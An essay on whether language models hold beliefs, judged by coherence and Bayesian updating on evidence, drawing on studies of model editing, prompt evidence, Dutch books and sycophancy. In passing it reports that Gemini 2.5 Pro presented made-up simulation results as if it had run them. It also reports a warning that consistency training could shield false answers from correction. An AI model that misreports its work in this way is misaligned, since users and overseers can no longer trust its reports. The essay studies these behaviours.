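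According to *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026), Davidson held that coherence alone is not enough, and that an interpreter must also be able to make sense of someone's beliefs as beliefs about a world they share. For example, when Joe comes home from a football match, Jane can tell from his mood what he believes about the result. If she thought he had made up what he saw, his beliefs would not be about anything definite. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 never contradicts itself about negations, but an interpreter cannot tell from its answers what it takes the world to be like.

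Similarly, on Hofweber and colleagues' view of function, training that penalised only incoherence would give a model's states the function of agreeing with one another, which the sentences of a fairy tale can do without being true. The states would acquire the function of being true only if the training also penalised inaccuracy.

Coherence is better evidence of belief if it extends to cases the training didn't cover. Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts to do better on one or two checks, without changing the model. The corrected forecasts didn't reliably do better on other checks, and they were no more accurate. Matta and colleagues found that common ways of improving calibration also left violations of coherence unchanged. But Dragonevskiy's models, when trained with the accuracy penalty, also became more coherent about chains of comparison (if A is larger than B and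 B is larger than C, then A is larger than C), though the training had only penalised conflicts between two answers. The improvement was small because the untrained model was already nearly coherent on these, but it suggests the models had learned more than a rule for making two numbers sum to 1.

Training for consistency can also go too far. Xu and colleagues taught a larger Qwen model 100 facts that were new to it, and trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Under misleading pressure, it was right about these facts 60.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33.4 per cent for the best of the usual training methods. A model could achieve this by ignoring that text, and the researchers warn that their method could be misused to protect false answers from correction. A model trained this way to answer that Palis held the post in 2012 might keep giving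 that answer even if it were shown union records that contradicted it.

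## Whether models revise their answers as evidence requires

Jaegwon Kim argued that evidential relations help give beliefs their contents. If he was right, the most direct way to test whether a model meets this requirement is to give it evidence and see whether its answers change as they should. Tests of calibration and consistency mostly assess the answers a model already gives, so a good almanac could pass many of them.

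Bayesian updating gives a standard for how far an answer should move. A coding agent is looking for a bug and has a credence of 0.30 that it is in the date parser, the part of the program that reads dates. The agent runs a test that has a probability of 0.8 of failing if the bug is there and 0.2 if it is somewhere else. The test fails, so the new credence should be

0.30 × 0.8 / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

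The same calculation is easier in odds. The agent starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the bug is in the parser. A failure is four times as likely if the bug is there, so the odds become 12 to 7, which is again a credence of 0.63. A second, independent test with the same result would raise the odds to 48 to 7, or a credence of 0.87. If the first test had passed, the credence should have fallen to about 0.10.

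The rule applies wherever the 0.30, the 0.8 and the 0.2 come from. Researchers can supply these numbers to test whether the model can work out what follows. Or they can ask the model for its own numbers and test whether its later answers fit its earlier ones. The second test is closer to what Kim had in mind.

### What counts as evidence for a model

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms for revising beliefs in response to evidence don't apply to many present models, even those trained for truthfulness. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others in conversation, but they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing its parameters, but that change is imposed from outside and isn't the model's response to a reason. Similarly, a woman who woke from brain surgery believing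 that she grew up in Lisbon would not have drawn a bad inference. Norms of coherence would still apply to her, though, and she would violate them if she also believed that she had never left Norway.

This is convincing about editing but much less convincing about conversation, since a chatbot can get evidence from its users and a coding agent can get it from error messages. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that a prompt is only more text for the model to continue. That is plausible for a pre-trained model, because a forged news report is as useful as a true one for predicting the article's next sentence.

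But on their own account, training can change what a model's states are supposed to do. If developers reward an agent for fixing bugs, and only the test results show where the bug is, the training favours states that change with the results. These states would then be supposed to respond to evidence, in the same sense that others are supposed to be true. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a more explicit version, in which researchers trained a model to copy a Bayesian program's predictions on a recommendation task. The model improved on that task and on others.

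However, the norms would apply only within a conversation, because a user's evidence normally doesn't change the model's parameters. If the believer is the model itself, rather than something that lasts for one conversation, Hofweber and colleagues are right about the model.

### Changing one sentence from outside

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, measured how far an edited model falls short of an ideal Bayesian agent. They trained a small model (83 million parameters) on 204 million tokens of artificial sentences about people and places. The sentences followed known patterns; for example, where someone studied made some occupations more likely than others. Because they had generated the text, they could calculate exactly what a Bayesian agent would conclude from it, both before and after learning one new fact.

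They then edited the model 5,000 times, each time adjusting its parameters until it completed one sentence differently. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. Given the patterns in the text, this made her more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer. The edited model gave the new university, but its answer about her occupation didn't change. It didn't even accept the statement that the new sentence was true.

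The model always completed the edited sentence as requested, but when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, it gave the right new answer only 1 per cent of the time. Its probabilities for these related facts were off by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 before the edit.

The experiment is weak evidence about whether today's chatbots are rational, because the model was tiny and seemed not to have learned what "not" and "or" mean even before the edits. Nobody had trained it for truthfulness either, so by Hofweber and colleagues' standard it was arational from the start. But the experiment shows that making a model produce a new sentence is not the same as giving it a new belief. If the new sentence about Coates's university doesn't change the model's answers to related questions, on Kim's view the model hasn't come to believe it.

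Hase and colleagues also explain why one might expect such edits to fail. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text and raters give fixed verdicts, so neither requires a model to keep up with changes in the world. This argument is good for changes to a model's parameters but weaker for how a model responds to new information within a text, since following the clues in a detective story, for example, makes the rest easier to predict.

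### Evidence in the prompt

In 2025, three other researchers put evidence in the prompt and left the parameters alone. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions such as which organelles animal cells use to turn food into energy. With each question they gave either no evidence or a passage of a certain kind. A sound passage explained that the answer is mitochondria, while a conflicting one said that animals use chloroplasts. A coincidental passage mentioned the right answer but only as a guess or a vague memory, and an irrelevant one might be about flat tyres. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

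| Passage in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Sound | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Sound, with conflicting sentences added | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Coincidental | 0.902 | 88% |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 70% |

Sound evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence more than conflicting evidence did, though it should have left confidence unchanged. This drop may be more reasonable than it looks, because a person who asks about cells and is given a passage on tyres, labelled as evidence, might wonder whether she has understood the question.

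The figures are also hard to compare with Bayes's rule, because each one is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If a model answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9, then receives the conflicting passage and answers "chloroplasts" with 0.8, its average confidence barely changes, but its credence in mitochondria falls from 0.9 to at most 0.2. To test updating, researchers have to measure the model's confidence in the same claim before and after it receives the evidence.

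The researchers also varied the quality of the evidence while keeping the right answer in it. Both models stated higher confidence when the passage came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, or from a controlled experiment rather than a casual witness. This is better evidence than the averages in the table that the models meet Jaegwon Kim's requirement, because an almanac can't distinguish good support from bad.

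*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger pre-trained models update on particular claims more consistently with the theorem than smaller ones. It measures consistency by the correlation between the updates a model makes and the ones it should make. Correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should in log odds would get a perfect score. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure to games. In the early rounds, updates read from a model's internal states were much closer to the Bayesian ones than the updates it stated, so poor stated updates may partly result from the model misreporting its internal ones.

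A model can also end up with the wrong probability because it started with the wrong one. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) showed models sequences of flips of a biased coin. The models often began with a mistaken idea of the coin's bias but then updated broadly as Bayes's rule requires, and most of the remaining error came from the starting point. An observer who looked only at the final probabilities would have blamed the updating. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain tested only Llama 3.1 70B, which did less well. When playing poker, it updated too little on what its opponent's actions revealed about the opponent's cards.

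Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account, measuring how far each update was from the Bayesian one. Some methods came close to Bayes's rule, while others seemed to use a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so calculating exactly from them gives the wrong answer.

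The coding agent shows how this can happen. The agent's stated probability of a failed test is 0.8 if the bug is in the date parser and 0.2 if it isn't, but the test is unreliable and the figures should be 0.5 and 0.45. After the test fails, the agent's credence that the bug is in the date parser should be about 0.32. If it updates on its stated figures, it will end up at 0.63. If it moves only to 0.35, it violates Bayes's rule by those figures but ends up much closer to the correct value. It may have learned that tests like this are unreliable even though its stated figures don't reflect this. In that case the stated figures are not its real degrees of belief, and its update may be more rational than it looks.

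A departure from Bayes's rule is weak evidence against belief. Kim asks that evidence bear on what a believer thinks, and a model that revises its answers by a rule of thumb can meet that requirement. He would have more reason to doubt that a model has beliefs if its answers moved in the wrong direction, or moved as much for an irrelevant passage about tyres as for a relevant one about cells.

### Models that reason and run programs

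The results change a good deal when models can reason before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used two tasks in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. In one, Twenty Questions, the model had to identify a hidden animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The hidden animal was one of 40, but the model could guess any animal. After each answer, the researchers compared the model's overall verdict on the candidate animals with what followed from its own judgements about single questions. For example, if the model treats it as very probable that a penguin would get a "yes" to "Does it swim?" and a "no" to "Does it fly?", those two answers together should raise its probability for penguins by a definite amount.

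The other task, ProteinWorld, used invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The names and numbers were new, so no model could have memorised the answers. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the chances of each result. The model then chose experiments and updated its probabilities as the results came in.

Five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6, did badly on Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld when they had to answer without reasoning first. By the end of the tasks, they gave the correct hypothesis a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments. Reasoning first helped all three models that could do it. On the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their probabilities became nearly exact, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian agent. In Twenty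 Questions, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula, and the only practical method was to simulate many random cases on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, so it reported made-up results as if it had. When the researchers let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

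ProteinWorld is partly an exercise in statistics. A student who calculates in an exam that a fictional patient has a 63 per cent chance of being ill doesn't thereby believe anything about a patient. The models' probabilities also affected which experiments they chose, but only within the exercise. Twenty Questions is less impressive as mathematics but a better test of Kim's requirement, because the model has to apply its own knowledge of penguins to the answer it receives. Its probabilities then change because of what the question means and what the animals are like, which is how Kim thought norms constrain a believer.

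The poor results without reasoning are harder to interpret. People also do such sums worse in their heads than on paper, and they have beliefs without the paper, so a capable model that updates well only when it reasons may still have beliefs when it answers at once. Filbry and colleagues found something similar for coherence at a single time, with models contradicting themselves far less when all the questions came in one conversation.

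### Losing money by changing one's mind

A bookmaker can exploit someone whose credences are incoherent, or someone whose credences are coherent now but will change in a way that doesn't fit the current ones. The second requires a diachronic Dutch book, a sequence of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss, even though each is fair by the bettor's credences at the time.

A Bayesian's current credence equals the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by their probabilities. The coding agent gave its test a 0.38 probability of failing, which would raise its credence to 0.63, and a 0.62 probability of passing, which would lower it to 0.10. The weighted average is 0.30, the agent's credence before the test. If the agent expected its credence to rise on average, it should have raised it already.

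Another agent has a credence of 0.30 that the bug is in the date parser and 0.55 that a certain test will point there. These credences are coherent, since tests can be wrong. But the agent will treat the result as conclusive, so its credence that the bug is in the date parser will go to 1 or 0. On average it will be 0.55, which is 0.25 too high.

Before the test, a bookmaker gives the agent 30 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the bug is in the parser. He also sells the agent a second ticket, for 55 cents, that pays one dollar if the test points to the parser. The agent is now down 25 cents. If the test points to the parser, the agent wins a dollar on the second ticket but spends it buying back the first, which it now values at a dollar. If the test points elsewhere, the agent wins nothing and buys the first ticket back for nothing. It has lost 25 cents in either case.

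Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated how bad this can get when a bettor can't risk more than it owns. They write D for the total variation distance between the current prediction and the expected later one. For a yes-or-no question, that is simply the difference between the two probabilities. The guaranteed loss can reach

D / (1 + D)

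of the bettor's initial wealth. With D = 0.25 it is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 per cent. In the example, the agent needs $1.25 to enter the bets, because it has paid out 25 cents and might still owe a dollar if the bug is in the parser and the test misses it.

As Reason and colleagues stress, this test checks only whether a system's predictions are consistent with each other, and a system can fail it without either its current or its later prediction being inaccurate. The test is also limited as evidence of belief. A system that never changes its predictions passes perfectly, because its expected later prediction is always its current one. To learn whether a model responds to evidence, researchers have to check both that its predictions change and that the changes average out to zero.

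*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied models that chose chemical experiments and saw the results. It estimated their beliefs from their written reasoning and, separately, from the experiments they proposed, and the two estimates agreed well. The study found no entrenchment, in which a model keeps moving further towards whatever it first favoured. It suggests instead that the first results overwrote most of the models' earlier beliefs, which is also a fault if they had good reasons for those beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' predictions drifted in ways that a Bayesian's could not.

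### Evidence and insistence

A model that drops its answer when a user objects may be responding to evidence or giving way to pressure. The two are hard to separate because a user's word is itself evidence. If a user is four times as likely to blame the date parser when the bug is there as when it isn't, his blaming it should raise the agent's confidence that the bug is there from 0.30 to 0.63, just as the failed test did.

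If the programmer repeats his objection more loudly, he adds no evidence, and the agent should stay at 0.63. An agent that treated each repetition as a new report would move to 0.87 after the first and 0.96 after the second. The move to 0.87 would be justified if a second programmer had found the same thing independently. One way to test whether a model weighs evidence is therefore to compare how far it moves when the same person repeats an objection and when a new, independent witness raises it. A model that moves equally far in both cases is counting objections instead of weighing evidence.

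The two conversations must differ only in the evidence. They should start with the same question and credence, propose the same alternative answer in the same tone, and have the same number of turns and about the same amount of text. Researchers should track the probability the model gives one claim, since looking only at whether its answer changes can hide a small shift or exaggerate it. They should also ask for the probabilities in the same order in both conversations. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models gave different probabilities, both before and after the evidence, when they were first asked how likely that evidence was. The order made no such difference to people.

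The alternative answer needs particular care because merely mentioning it may affect the model's response. In an experiment by Minsu Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o got 88 per cent of the science questions right after a passage that named the answer only as a guess or vague memory, almost as many as after a proper explanation. It may have recognised the right answer once it saw it. On school mathematics problems, where recognition helps less, a passage with the right answer but faulty reasoning raised its score from 24 to 54 per cent, while sound reasoning raised it to 97. The model responded to the quality of the reasoning, but it also adopted many answers from passages that gave no good reason for them.

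Whether a model should revise an answer also depends on who is speaking. Hase and colleagues point out that a bare instruction to believe that the Space Needle is in London has no source or context, so nobody can say whether a model ought to accept it. Developers may want a model to accept corrections from them but resist the same sentence from a stranger. Such a model is consistent as long as the difference reflects how reliable the speakers are. If it defers to people because they have the power to change it, it is obeying them, and its credence should not have changed.

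How much a model should revise its answer also depends on its background beliefs. A model trained on hundreds of accounts of a bug may be right to give little weight to a single failed test that would persuade a newcomer. Evaluations should therefore use claims about which the model starts out uncertain, or first measure how strongly it holds them. They should also include evidence that favours the model's original answer. A model biased towards agreeing with the user will change its confidence readily when the evidence supports the user and hardly at all when it doesn't, whereas Bayes's rule treats both cases alike.

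Even then, the agent might have changed its number only to please the user, so the researchers should also check whether the new number fits the agent's later choices, such as which file it opens first. None of the experiments above varies evidence and insistence together in this way. They show that capable models can follow evidence, but not how often evidence is the reason a model changes its answer in an ordinary conversation.
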